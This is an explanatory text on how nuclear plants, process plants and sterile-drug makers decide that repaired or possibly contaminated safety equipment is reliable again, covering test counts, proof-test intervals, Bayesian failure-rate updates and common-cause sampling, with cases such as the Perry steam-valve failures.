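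In 1993 the NRC approved a plan that would have let plants move the accelerated testing requirements from their licences to their own maintenance programmes in 1996, when a new federal rule on monitoring maintenance was due to take effect. The staff then decided that plants didn't need to wait, and that the NRC didn't need to require accelerated testing at all. Under the 1994 letter, a plant could ask to drop accelerated testing and its special reports on generator failures if it promised to run its generators under the new maintenance rule within 90 days of approval.

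This meant analysing the root cause of each failure, correcting it, and keeping up preventive maintenance. The plant also had to set limits on failures and time out of service. After a second failure that better maintenance could have prevented, or if the generator exceeded either limit, the plant had to set specific goals and monitor the generator against them.

Under the maintenance rule, engineers could therefore respond much sooner. A generator with a PFD of 10% takes 40 monthly tests, on average, to fail four times, but engineers would look for the cause after the first failure. The limit on time out of service also discouraged plants from testing or servicing a generator so much that it was often unavailable.

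But the approach depends on engineers being able to find the cause. Grant and colleagues found that many failures during real demands came from temperature and pressure switches that intermittently shut the engine down. In about half of the failures involving instruments and controls, staff found no cause and restarted the generator without repairing anything. More tests may then be the only new evidence available, and it would be sensible to run them even though no rule requires it. They should be long enough, and far enough apart, to give the fault a chance to return.

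The underlying cause of a failure, if there is one, may have little to do with the latest repair. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC concluded in April 2024 that engineers responsible for one make of generator had failed to develop suitable preventive maintenance for its fuel injectors. Seven successful tests with new injectors would not correct the maintenance problem, because the next set could wear out in the same way.

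The NRC's current guide on emergency generators, Regulatory Guide 1.9, Revision 5 (2021), has no seven-test rule. The NRC instead recommends suitable testing and maintenance, with an appropriate level of causal analysis for every failure. It still uses test counts, mainly for equipment without a long record. New types of power source must show 95% reliability at 95% confidence, and gas turbine generators need enough successful starts and load runs to demonstrate at least 95% reliability.

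### Reliability before and after the change

No one ran a controlled comparison of plants with and without accelerated testing. Generators improved while it was in force, from starting about 94% of the time in the 1970s to the 98% reliability that Beckjord reported in 1989. But plants were also changing their maintenance and reducing cold starts at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra tests. Grant and colleagues found no significant trend between 1987 and 1993.

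For later years, Ma (2025), in *System Study*, gives the number of failures and demands at 93 US reactors for each year from 1998 to 2024. Adding these up over three five-year periods gives the following rates:

| Period | Failed to start | Started but failed to take load and run |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 60 of 23,210 (0.26%) | 54 of 20,380 (0.26%) |
| 2007–2011 | 68 of 21,142 (0.32%) | 82 of 18,317 (0.45%) |
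| 2020–2024 | 38 of 19,293 (0.20%) | 34 of 16,746 (0.20%) |

Failures were rare in the decades after the NRC made accelerated testing optional. The rate rose temporarily, but more than ten years after the 1994 letter, so the letter probably didn't cause the rise. The figures are strong evidence that generators can stay reliable without a seven-test rule, but they can't show whether a few unreliable generators would have recovered faster with one.

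More than 95% of the demands are tests, so the rates could be misleading if generators did worse in real emergencies. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, checked for this and found that failures on real demands were consistent with estimates based mostly on tests. But real demands are few, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed.

Time out of service has been a larger problem than failures to start. Grant and colleagues estimated a 4.4% chance that a generator would not do its job in an eight-hour emergency, even allowing for quick fixes by operators. About 70% of that was the chance that the generator would already be out of service for maintenance. Studies behind the NRC's station blackout rule had assumed that a generator would be unavailable because of maintenance 0.7% of the time, but the actual figure was about 3%.

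The share is lower now but still important. In Ma's figures for 2020 to 2024, maintenance and testing made generators unavailable for about 1.3% of the time that reactors were running, more than three times the combined 0.4% chance of failing to start or to take load. Generators that had started and taken their load failed 24 times in about 36,800 hours of further running, which implies a roughly 1.5% chance of failing during the rest of a 24-hour emergency. Extra one-hour tests are best at finding faults that stop a generator from starting or taking load, and they can add to the time it is out of service.

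## How do process plants decide that a repaired safety function is reliable enough?

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms use safety instrumented functions, each of which detects one dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state. A function has a sensor, a logic unit and a final element, usually a valve. For example, the sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, the logic unit compares it with a limit, and the valve shuts off the flow into the vessel if the pressure is too high. The function fails if any of the three parts fails, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly the sum of theirs.

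IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry and keeps its four safety integrity levels (SILs), whose ranges Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, set out as follows:

| Level | Average PFD | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
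| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These ranges apply to functions that seldom have to act. For functions that act often, engineers normally use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

At one test a year, it would take about 300 years to get the 299 passes needed to show that a function meets the 1% limit for SIL 2. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from the failure rates of the parts. They use proof tests to find hidden faults, and they use the number of faults found to check whether the assumed rates were right.

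### The average PFD between tests

The zero-failure formula treats a mechanism as having the same chance of failing on every demand. Process engineers usually assume instead that a hidden fault develops at some moment between two tests and stays until the next test reveals it. If hidden faults develop at a constant rate λ, the probability that one is present t hours after a perfect test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The PFD therefore starts at zero after each test and climbs to about λτ just before the next, where τ is the interval between tests. Its average is half of that:

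average PFD ≈ λτ/2

Houston applied this formula to the pair of breakers at Salem. Green and Bell work through an example of a function that develops 1.6 hidden faults per million hours, or one in about 71 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), its average PFD is 0.70%, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing every two years doubles this to 1.4%, and the function drops to SIL 1. After ten years without a test, the average is 7%. To stay in SIL 2, this function must be tested at least about every 17 months.

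In this model, passing a perfect test once after a repair is enough to show that the function works at that moment, but it gives almost no information about the fault rate λ. A valve that develops a fault every two years is as likely to pass that test as one that develops a fault every 70 years, and the difference appears only as later faults occur.

### Faults that a proof test misses

Few proof tests can reveal every hidden fault. The share that a test can reveal is called its proof test coverage. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a full test would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Others can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing workers to high pressure or toxic material. Green and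 Bell add that common omissions include checking that a valve closes completely and that the narrow tubes connecting a sensor to the process are clear.

A fault that the test can't reveal stays until someone overhauls the equipment or a real demand exposes it. If c is the coverage and T is the time between overhauls that restore the equipment to as-new condition, the average PFD is about

c × λτ/2 + (1 − c) × λT/2

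For the function above, with a yearly test, 90% coverage and an overhaul every ten years, the two terms are 0.63% and 0.70%. Their sum is 1.3%, which is over the 1% limit, so the function no longer meets SIL 2. Monthly testing would lower the total to 0.75%, but even more frequent testing couldn't bring it below 0.70%, because the second term doesn't contain τ. Keeping the yearly test and overhauling the function every five years would also bring the total back under 1%.

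Engineers estimate coverage by listing the ways each part can fail and judging which ones the test would reveal, and they sometimes take a figure from the manufacturer. If the coverage in this example were really 80%, the ten-year average would be almost 2%.

The test needed after a repair depends on how the fault was found. If the yearly proof test found it, passing that test again is good evidence that the fault is gone. If the proof test missed the fault and a real demand on the safety function or an overhaul exposed it, the same test can't confirm the repair, however many times the crew repeats it. The crew needs a different test or a direct inspection, and engineers should lower their estimate of the proof test's coverage, the share of faults it can detect.

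### The best interval between tests

More frequent testing shortens the time a fault stays hidden, but the function may be out of service during each test. If a test takes d hours, testing makes the function unavailable for a fraction d/τ of the time. Adding the hidden faults gives a total of

λτ/2 + d/τ

The total is lowest where a small change in τ alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so that λ/2 = d/τ². The best interval is therefore

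τ = √(2d/λ)

If each test of Green and Bell's function takes two hours, the best interval between tests is about 66 days, which leaves the function unavailable 0.25% of the time. The exact choice matters little, since any interval between one and four months keeps unavailability below about a third of a percent. But daily testing would make the function unavailable 8.3% of the time, more than ten times as much as yearly testing.

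Because of the square root, a function that develops faults four times as often needs testing only twice as often. If the recent 0.4% failure rate of US diesel generators came entirely from faults that developed between monthly tests, and each test took an hour, the best interval between tests would be 25 days. For a generator ten times worse, it would be eight days. The NRC's old weekly interval was therefore about right for finding new faults in a poor generator, but extra tests would not reduce failures caused by the stress of starting.

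Process plants usually test much less often than this formula suggests. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008), written for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives typical intervals of 3 to 36 months. Some tests require the plant to shut down, so operators combine them with planned maintenance. The function isn't needed during a shutdown, so the time spent testing reduces production but not safety.

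Tests can also wear equipment out, as they did with the generators, or leave it in the wrong state. A technician may calibrate a sensor incorrectly or forget to reopen the small valve that connects it to the process. Suppose this happens in a fraction q of tests, and the next test always reveals it. The function is then unavailable for an extra fraction q of the time, however long the interval between tests. If q is 1%, the function can't meet SIL 2, and the crew would gain more from having a second person check the work than from changing the test schedule.

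### What the standards require after a fault

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to plan their response to faults before any occur. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, quotes the main clauses. Operators need written procedures for diagnosing a fault, repairing it and revalidating the function, which means confirming again that it meets its specification. They must also analyse any difference between the function's expected and actual behaviour. None of these clauses specifies how many tests a repaired function must pass.

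The records should show what the test found. Green and Bell ask for the condition of the equipment before and after the work, the repair, the result of the retest, and a judgement on whether the function would have worked in a real emergency. A valve that closes in 14 seconds instead of 10 has failed its test, but it may still have been fast enough to prevent an accident.

The electronics detect some faults through self-checks and raise an alarm. In *Proof testing of safety-instrumented systems*, Liu and Rausand point out that the same item can also have a hidden fault, and they propose testing the item for hidden faults when such an alarm occurs. This makes sense because the item is already out of service, so a full proof test adds little downtime.

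A modification requires more work than a repair. Hauge and Lundteigen explain that when a plant changes a safety system's hardware or software, the standards require engineers to return to the appropriate design stage, in some cases the original hazard analysis. They must assess how the change affects this system, other systems and the independence between them. Any software change counts as a modification, however small. Replacing a worn valve with an identical one usually does not, but replacing it with a different make could change the failure rate, the closing time and the coverage of the old test.

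Revalidation should also check whether the function is still adequate for its job. Grone, who works for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, describes a refinery heater with a SIL 1 function that shut it down when the fuel gas pressure fell too low. Its designers expected a demand about once in 30 years. After budget cuts, the plant serviced a gas filter once a year instead of four times, and the filter began to clog. An auditor found five shutdowns in five years. At that rate of one demand a year, the heater needed a SIL 3 function. The plant had tested every device regularly, but no number of passed tests would have revealed the problem, because the assumed demand rate was wrong.

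### Comparing failures with the rate assumed in design

A single safety function fails too rarely for operators to check its assumed failure rate, so they pool data from similar equipment. If n devices run for t hours each and develop hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour, the expected number of hidden faults is nλt. In Hauge and Lundteigen's example, a plant has 500 smoke detectors, each with an assumed rate of one hidden fault per million hours. The plant should therefore find about four faults a year, which becomes its target. The target is the same whether the crew tests the detectors two or four times a year.

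Some Norwegian companies had instead divided the number of failures by the number of tests. That figure looks like a PFD, but it rises when tests are further apart because more faults accumulate before each test. Companies often used one fixed limit for a whole class of equipment without adjusting it for the time between tests.

Hauge and Lundteigen ask for an analysis of the causes whenever the count is above target. But such a count is weak evidence that the assumed rate was wrong, because detectors that exactly match their design rate would produce five or more faults in about 44% of years. The analysis is still worthwhile because it may find a cause that can be removed, but changing the assumed rate or the test interval needs more evidence.

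### Updating the failure rate

Hauge and Lundteigen's method for combining the design rate with experience is Bayesian, like the calculations for zero failures, but it applies to a rate per hour. The engineer supplies the design rate λ and a higher, conservative estimate λ_c. The gap between them represents the uncertainty about λ. Two numbers then describe the prior:

α = λ / (λ_c − λ)² and γ = αλ

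After x faults in a total of T device-hours, the new estimate is

(γ + x) / (α + T)

The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen γ faults in α hours. The default for λ_c is twice λ, which makes γ equal to 1 and α equal to 1/λ. The formula then simplifies to

new rate = λ × (1 + faults observed) / (1 + faults expected)

Hauge and Lundteigen also set a minimum of 0.5 faults per million hours for λ_c. Without this minimum, a very optimistic design rate could outweigh years of bad experience. For a design rate of one fault per 100 million hours, the default would require over 10,000 device-years before experience counted as much as the prior.

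Suppose Green and Bell's function has a hidden fault after five years, and the plant has only one such function. The expected number of faults in that time was 0.07, so the new estimate is 1.6 × 2/1.07, or 3.0 faults per million hours. With yearly tests, its average PFD is now 1.3%, so the crew would have to test it every nine months to keep it in SIL 2. The estimate would return to 1.6 only after another 66 years without a fault.

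The conclusion changes if the plant has 20 identical functions and this is the only fault among them in five years. The plant should then have expected 1.4 faults, and the new estimate is 1.3 per million hours, slightly below the design rate. How worrying one failure is therefore depends on how much equipment ran without failing. But pooling the records of all 20 functions is justified only if they are alike in ways that affect reliability, such as their maintenance and the fluid they handle. For equipment with few units or very low failure rates, Hauge and Lundteigen doubt that recalculating the rate is useful.

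### A case with too many failures

Hauge and Lundteigen's main worked example has 35 blowdown valves, which release gas from a plant in an emergency. The crew tests each valve once a year. The fault rate assumed in the design is 2.9 hidden faults per million valve-hours. Over three years the valves accumulate about 920,000 valve-hours, so the expected number of faults is 2.7. In the example the crew finds one fault, and in a variant it finds none.

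The Bayesian estimate is then 6.3 faults per million hours. The guideline allows engineers to drop the design rate and use experience alone once the number of faults multiplied by the hours exceeds 3 million. Here the product is 6.4 million, and the rate from experience alone is 7.6 faults per million hours.

The guideline's simple rule for test intervals uses this second estimate and its 90% confidence interval. The lower limit is the 5% point of the chi-squared distribution with 2x degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is the 95% point with 2x + 2 degrees of freedom, both divided by 2T. If the estimate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval is above the design rate, the plant must halve the test interval. If the estimate is less than half the design rate and the whole confidence interval is below the design rate, the plant may consider doubling the test interval.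 For seven faults, the confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 14.3 faults per million hours, which is entirely above the design rate of 2.9, so the valves must be tested every six months instead of every year. With six faults, the lower limit would be 2.84, below the design rate, and the test interval would stay the same.

A more flexible procedure multiplies the old interval by the ratio of the design rate to the Bayesian estimate. It then rounds the result towards the old interval, using a fixed list of 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. The interval can never more than double or halve, and a full doubling or halving also has to satisfy the simple rule. For the 35 valves this gives the following results:

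| Faults in three years | Bayesian estimate (per million hours) | New test interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 24 months |
| 1 | 1.6 | 18 months |
| 2 or 3 | 2.4 or 3.2 | 12 months |
| 4 to 6 | 4.0 to 5.5 | 9 months |
| 7 | 6.3 | 6 months |

Hauge and Lundteigen call their approach conservative because it takes a lot of evidence to change an interval. That is cautious only when the change means less testing. If the valves' true rate were twice the design rate, they would have only about a 29% chance of reaching seven faults in three years, so the simple rule would usually leave them on yearly tests. The rule requires less evidence to relax the schedule. No faults in three years is enough to consider doubling the interval, and valves that only match the design rate have a 7% chance of having none, compared with a 2% chance of reaching seven. The flexible procedure is better for safety because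 it shortens the interval after four faults. Green and Bell's advice also favours safety, since they would generally change the assumed rate only if experience is worse than expected.

Halving the test interval also doesn't fully make up for the extra faults. At the design fault rate, yearly tests give each valve an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1.3%. At 7.6 faults per million hours, tests every six months give 1.7%. Closing the remaining gap requires removing the causes of the faults. If sand in the gas damaged all seven valves, or one technician calibrated several sensors wrongly, Hauge and Lundteigen recommend finding and correcting the cause instead of testing more often.

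If engineers do remove the cause, the seven faults may overstate the future rate. Hauge and Lundteigen count the whole record unless the plant has redesigned or replaced the equipment, in which case they count only the relevant period. Vatn's *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* instead multiplies the old evidence by 0.9 at each update. (One formula prints 0.0, clearly a misprint.) With an update every three years, evidence loses half its weight in about 20 years, so a successful repair lowers the estimated rate only slowly. Vatn also sets the estimate above the average, at a value that the true rate has about a 70% chance of falling below. With Hauge and Lundteigen's prior, this estimate is 7.1 per million hours for the seven faults.

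These rules date from 2008, and SINTEF has since revised them. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) also includes methods for updating failure rates and choosing test intervals.

### Protection while the function is out of service

During a repair, the crew often has to bypass the function, which means blocking its action so that the work doesn't shut down the plant. The PFD is 100% during a bypass. If Green and Bell's function is bypassed for 72 hours in a year, its average PFD rises by 0.8 percentage points, which is more than a year's hidden faults contribute. The total of 1.5% is outside the SIL 2 range.

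Plants therefore limit how long a bypass may last. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the limit should come from the repair time or online test interval assumed in the SIL calculation. If engineers assumed an eight-hour repair, a three-day bypass invalidates their result. If a repair will take longer than assumed, the operator can add protection or stop the process.

Such added protection is called a compensating measure. For a failed high-pressure shutdown, a plant might post an operator with an independent pressure gauge and a valve to close by hand, or run the vessel at a lower pressure. Posting an operator helps only if that person has enough time to act and can still see the pressure when the usual sensor is wrong. *§ 26 Safety systems*, a rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires companies to decide on these measures in advance, put them in place as quickly as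 possible, and keep the relevant staff informed of every safety system's status at all times. Deciding in advance prevents a crew that is being pushed to keep producing from inventing a convenient measure when a safety system fails.

Long delays can turn a temporary measure into the normal way of running a plant. The trade magazine Offshore reported that a follow-up audit at the Norne oil field found that work on serious weaknesses in safety barriers was still taking longer than planned. Havtil asked the operator, Equinor, to assess whether to restrict activity there.

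US nuclear plants' operating licences set fixed time limits for restoring safety equipment. The Comanche Peak specification in *Affected Technical Specification Pages* gave staff 72 hours from the first loss to have both required diesel generators working again. If they missed the deadline, they had six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the plant still hot, and another 30 hours to cool it down. If both generators were out, staff had two hours to restore one. They also had to check both connections to the outside grid within an hour, and again at least every eight hours.

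A fixed limit leaves little room for argument, but it applies to each outage separately and doesn't cap the total. Three 72-hour repairs in a year would put a generator out of service for about 2.5% of that year. A deadline can also encourage hurried repairs, so the test before the return to service has to be good enough to catch the resulting mistakes.

### Returning a function to service in stages

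The NRC's seven generator tests must be at least a day apart, so they take at least six days, twice the 72-hour limit. A plant could therefore finish them only after the generator was back in service. Most evidence about a failure rate also comes after the equipment returns to service, so a cautious plant can restore its reliance on a repaired function in stages, keeping other protection in place while the evidence builds up.

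The crew repairs the function and runs the first tests with the process stopped or the compensating measures active. They should test the whole path from sensor to valve under conditions as close as practical to a real demand. If they can test only part of the path, Hauge and Lundteigen would count only that part as tested. A pass shows that the function can work, but the bypass is still on at this stage.

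Someone then removes the bypass and, preferably, someone else checks that it is gone. A forgotten bypass is a hidden fault that the previous test couldn't have revealed, because the bypass was supposed to be in place during that test. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore ask for instructions on how to remove the bypass and verify its removal, and for a log that is handed over between shifts. The compensating measures should end only after this check.

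In the next stage, the function protects the plant, but the crew tests it again sooner than usual. Suppose 5% of repairs leave a weakness, such as a loose connection, that disables the function within the first month. If the next test were a year away, these faults would add 4.8 percentage points to the average PFD for that year. An extra test after one month would reduce this to about 0.2 percentage points. Hauge and Lundteigen exclude early failures of new equipment from the long-term rate, which is reasonable for choosing a permanent test interval, but the plant is still exposed to those failures.

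How long the plant should keep the shorter interval depends on what the investigation found. If the cause was a defective part, the crew has replaced it, and similar equipment has a good record, passing one or two early tests may be enough to justify returning to yearly tests. If nobody found the cause, the plant could keep testing the single function every six months until someone does. At the updated rate of 3.0 faults per million hours, this would hold the function's average PFD at about 0.65%, slightly better than the 0.70% assumed in the original design.

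## When contamination or another shared cause is suspected, what else must be tested?

Testing a repaired function more often is enough only if the fault is confined to that function. Dirty air, a bad batch of parts or a mistaken procedure can affect other equipment too, so engineers have to decide what else to test.

Contamination is unwanted material in equipment or, for an AI model, data or signals that reached its training or testing by mistake. Unlike a cracked spring, which stays cracked and disables one valve, dirt can reach many valves through the same pipe. It can jam a valve on one attempt and blow clear on the next, and the same source can dirty the valve again after cleaning. Dirt was only one of several suspected causes of the Salem breaker failures, but other plants have had clearer cases.

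Many such failures involved the compressed air that nuclear plants use to move valves. According to NRC's *Potentially Significant Equipment Failures Resulting from Contamination of Air-Operated Systems* (1981), water collected in July 1981 at the lowest point of the air lines at the Palisades plant in Michigan, where a control valve sat. The valve would not stay open, and the plant lost both of the parallel trains that remove leftover heat from the reactor. The same month, a valve at Rancho Seco in California closed too slowly because of desiccant, the grains that dry the air. Only one valve had malfunctioned, but the agency's analysts saw a threat to about 130 safety-related items, according to NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Generic Issue 43 and Generic Letter 88-14*.

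### Valves that worked on the second try

The Perry plant in Ohio had eight main steam isolation valves, two on each of its four steam lines. If a line breaks, they have to close within five seconds to limit the release of radioactive material. On 29 October 1987, one took 22.8 seconds to close. Operators tried it twice more, and it closed in about three seconds both times (NRC, 1988). They then tested the other seven. The second valve on the same line took 77 seconds and a valve on another line took 11.9, and both closed normally on the next attempt.

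Before that night, the plant had recorded 78 closures, of which two were slow by 0.3 seconds or less. If each valve had a 2 in 78 chance of being slow, independently of the others, at least three of the eight would be slow in about one in 1,200 rounds of testing, so a shared cause was a much better explanation than bad luck.

The plant's managers thought that impurities had blocked the air controls and that moving the valves had blown the impurities out. They declared all three valves fit for use the same night, though nobody had seen any impurities and the successful retests could not show whether the cause was gone. But they agreed with the NRC to test the valves again within a week.

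On 3 November both valves on the first line failed again. One took 18 seconds to close, and the other did not close during the 2 minutes and 49 seconds that operators held the switch. Each then closed normally. The evening before, the plant had completed a test that closed the valves a tenth of the way and found nothing wrong. According to later calculations, the plant would have had between 79 and 120 seconds to shut a broken line before the release exceeded federal dose guidelines. The second valve took longer than that, so only the first could have shut the line in time.

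Investigators took the air controls apart. Each contained a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that had to let air out before the main valve could close. In the three that had failed, the rubber discs had hardened, and some rubber had squeezed into the exhaust opening. A disc could apparently stick after a long time in one position, and one attempt was enough to free it. The test that had qualified these parts for hot conditions operated them once a day, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. The NRC's team blamed heat from steam leaks near the three valves, possibly combined with oil in the air, so the failures did share a cause, though probably not the one the managers had suspected.

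Staff replaced three of the eight solenoid valves and rebuilt the other five. The plant restarted and completed a test that closed all the steam lines, but on 29 November one of the rebuilt valves stuck until a light tap on its body freed it. Edelman (1987), in *Augmented Inspection Team (AIT) Status and Commitments*, explains that a sliver of rubber about four millimetres long had fallen into the valve from an old seal during the rebuild. Staff had not opened the half of the valve where the sliver lay because they believed they already knew the cause of the earlier failures. The main valve it controlled had closed on time on both 29 October and 3 November, so a precaution against a shared fault had introduced a new fault into working equipment.

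### How many of the others to test

Perry could test all eight valves in an evening. When a plant has dozens or hundreds of similar units, it usually tests a sample first. Suppose a group of 40 contains four bad units and the crew tests ten chosen at random. The crew finds none of the bad ones only if all four are among the 30 it leaves untested, which has a probability of

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 30%

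The zero-failure formula does not apply exactly here because the group is finite. Each sound unit the crew removes makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be bad, so finding a bad one takes fewer tests than the formula gives.

| Bad units among 40 | Chance that ten tests find none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 38 |
| 2 | 56% | 31 |
| 4 | 30% | 21 |
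| 8 | 8% | 12 |

Testing a sample is therefore a good way to detect a widespread fault but a poor way to rule out a fault in one or two units. If a single bad unit could cause an accident, the crew has to test nearly every unit.

The table applies only if a bad unit always fails its test. If contamination makes a bad unit fail only half the time, testing ten units misses all four bad ones 58% of the time instead of 30%. Even testing all 40 once would miss them 6% of the time. In that case, opening a unit and looking for dirt may be better than operating it.

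Random selection makes sense when nobody knows which units are most at risk. If investigators know how the contamination travels, they should start where it would collect, such as the lowest point of an air line or the valves nearest a steam leak. Finding nothing there is stronger evidence than finding nothing in a random sample of the same size.

The crew also has to record what it finds in units that still work. In 1986 dust caused a solenoid valve in another Perry system to leak. The plant reported that it had inspected a similar valve on the same air line and found no further problems. The following year, NRC inspectors read the work order and learned that staff had found small amounts of black dust in the second valve and had cleaned and rebuilt it. The second valve had not failed, but the dust was evidence that the contamination had spread.

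### Rules for widening the sample

The nuclear plant operation and maintenance code from ASME, an American engineering society, specifies how far to extend testing after a failure. Plants test only some of the valves in each group of similar pressure relief valves at a time. If one opens at a pressure too far from its setting, the plant must test two more from the group, and then all the rest if either of those fails.

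The first step is a fairly weak check. Suppose a group of 20 relief valves has four bad ones, and the first sample of four valves includes one of them. The two extra valves tested will both be sound 65% of the time. If they are, testing stops and the other three bad valves stay in service until their scheduled tests.

The code treats snubbers differently. These are shock absorbers that let pipes move slowly as they warm up but hold them still in an earthquake. Under one of the code's plans, a plant tests 10% of a group and then at least another 5% for every snubber that fails. Failures in the extra samples also require more tests, so the total can keep growing.

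How well this works depends on the size of the group. With 400 snubbers, 40 of them bad, the first sample of 40 has about a 1% chance of missing every bad one. Each failure then leads to 20 more tests, which on average find two more failures, so the plant will normally end up testing the whole group. With 40 snubbers, four of them bad, the first sample is only four, and it misses every bad one 64% of the time. If it does find one, the two extra tests have a 16% chance of finding another. Small groups therefore need a larger percentage tested than large ones.

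Knowing the cause helps engineers decide which other units to test. If they trace a failure to one delivery of seals, testing every unit with seals from that delivery is more useful than testing another random 5% of units.

### Testing the other generators

A plant has few enough backup diesel generators to test them all, but deciding whether it should is harder because tests cause wear and lost time. The NRC staff's 1992 advice, reprinted in *Affected Technical Specification Pages*, is to test the other generators within eight hours when one is out of service, unless it is out for planned maintenance or testing. After an unexpected fault, the plant can skip these tests only if it has conclusively ruled out a shared cause, so an unexplained failure counts as a possible common-cause failure.

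Starting each remaining generator once is a strong test for a shared fault that stops an engine every time, such as water in the fuel, but a much weaker test for a fault that stops it only sometimes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second generator has the same fault as the first, and that the fault would prevent half of its starts. After one successful start, the chance that the second generator has the fault is still about 5%.

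A diesel generator can also still start when damage is well advanced. In January 1985, one of four generators at the Fermi plant in Michigan shut down because of low oil pressure. According to NRC's *Recent Engine Failures of Emergency Diesel Generators* (1985), staff inspected the other three and found damaged bearings in one and early wear in two. The plant's owner blamed poor lubrication during fast starts. It had stopped oiling the engines by hand before starts a year earlier, and the failed engine had started about 100 times since then. Starting each of the other three once within eight hours might not have revealed the damage.

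Oil samples from a generator at the McGuire plant in North Carolina contained metal some months before its engine failed, but staff attributed the metal to normal wear of new bearings. After the failure, they opened the plant's other engine, found scoring there too, and replaced all its main bearings. The eight-hour test can show whether the plant has a working generator at the time, but oil samples and inspections are better for judging whether it will still have one a month later.

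A generator at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had contamination that tests could not have revealed at first. Nuclear Engineering International reports that foreign material probably entered it during maintenance in August 2020. The larger pieces had no detectable effect on performance until they broke down enough to get into a fuel injector, and nobody did any work on the fuel system that would have exposed them. A cylinder eventually failed during a routine test.

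The plant's investigation traced the failure to lax enforcement of the rules for keeping foreign material out of equipment. This could have affected anything workers opened during the same maintenance period, not only generators, so the dates and crews in the work records would be a better guide to what needed checking than a list of similar engines. At North Anna 2 in Virginia, the weak point was a relay whose design let foreign material in. The remedy there included new instructions for receiving, storing and unpacking relays, since the material could get in before anyone installed them.

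### Checking the source as well as the equipment

In 1981 the NRC listed precautions against dirty air, such as checking its moisture and inspecting filters, but it did not ask every plant to test for dirty air until seven years later. In 1983 its staff recommended dropping the issue, but the agency's safety advisers and its own analysts wanted a broader study. NRC's *Air Systems Problems at U.S. Light Water Reactors* (1987) announced the resulting study, which covered more than two dozen events in which air problems had caused a safety-related system to fail.

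In August 1988, NRC's Generic Letter 88-14, *Instrument Air Supply System Problems Affecting Safety-Related Equipment*, required plants to test whether their air met the recommendations of the manufacturers whose equipment used it, and whether air-operated safety equipment would work as expected, including after a loss of the normal air supply. Plants also had to describe how they would keep the air clean. They had 180 days to reply but could delay disruptive tests until the next planned shutdown.

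Few of the plants had a specific reason to suspect their own equipment, but many found problems. *Recently discovered safety system problems resulting from air system deficiencies* describes numerous deficiencies, many of which had existed for years and could have seriously hampered a plant's response to an accident. At one plant, tests showed that many valves and ventilation dampers with backup air tanks would not have worked properly without the normal air supply. Ordinary tests with that supply running would not have revealed this.

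According to the NRC, the probability that an air-operated valve would fail on demand fell by at least two-thirds between 1987 and 2003. The underlying analysis did not explain the drop, and plants were also improving their maintenance in other ways, so the letter was probably only partly responsible. According to a 2012 NRC training manual, air-related failures of important equipment were still occurring.

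A clean air sample also doesn't rule out earlier contamination. At Perry, workers had used temporary compressors in July and August 1987, and the NRC's team warned that blowing air through the lines months later would probably not reveal anything the compressors had let in. That material could already have damaged the valves. Sampling can overstate contamination too. Filter papers from Perry had collected particles larger than the 40-micron limit, but Edelman suspected that most were dust from the room, picked up while people handled the papers. An electronic particle counter later found nothing larger than 20 microns.

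Replacing every unit can introduce a new shared weakness. After three steam isolation valves failed to close quickly at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the plant replaced solenoid valves that contained Viton rubber with ones that contained EPDM rubber. The Brunswick plant in North Carolina had the same kind of failure with EPDM in 1985 and switched to Viton. Viton tolerates heat and oil better than EPDM does, but it tolerates radiation less well. The NRC told other plants about Brunswick in 1986, but the Perry plant, which used EPDM, decided it did not need to act because its parts had passed their qualification tests and its air was supposed to be free of oil.

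### What three clean runs prove

Makers of sterile drugs have an explicit rule for how many tests to run after contamination. To check a filling line, staff replace the drug with a liquid in which microbes grow well, run the line, then keep the filled containers at a suitable temperature and look for growth. A run typically fills at least 5,000 to 10,000 containers, and one contaminated container fails the run. After a failed run, Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide* requires at least three consecutive successful runs to show that the process is back under control. The European Union's Annex 1, revised in 2022, normally sets the same minimum.

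After three clean runs in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of contaminated runs is 63%. A line that contaminates one run in three would pass all three runs about 30% of the time, and one that contaminates one run in ten would pass 73% of the time. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 clean runs in a row, or almost 30 years at the usual rate of one run every six months.

Counting containers instead of runs can overstate the evidence, because containers in one run share the same air, equipment and operators. Three clean runs of 10,000 containers each put the upper bound at 1 contaminated container in 10,000 only if the containers are independent. If the danger is a torn glove that occasionally spoils a whole run, the 30,000 containers amount to only three observations.

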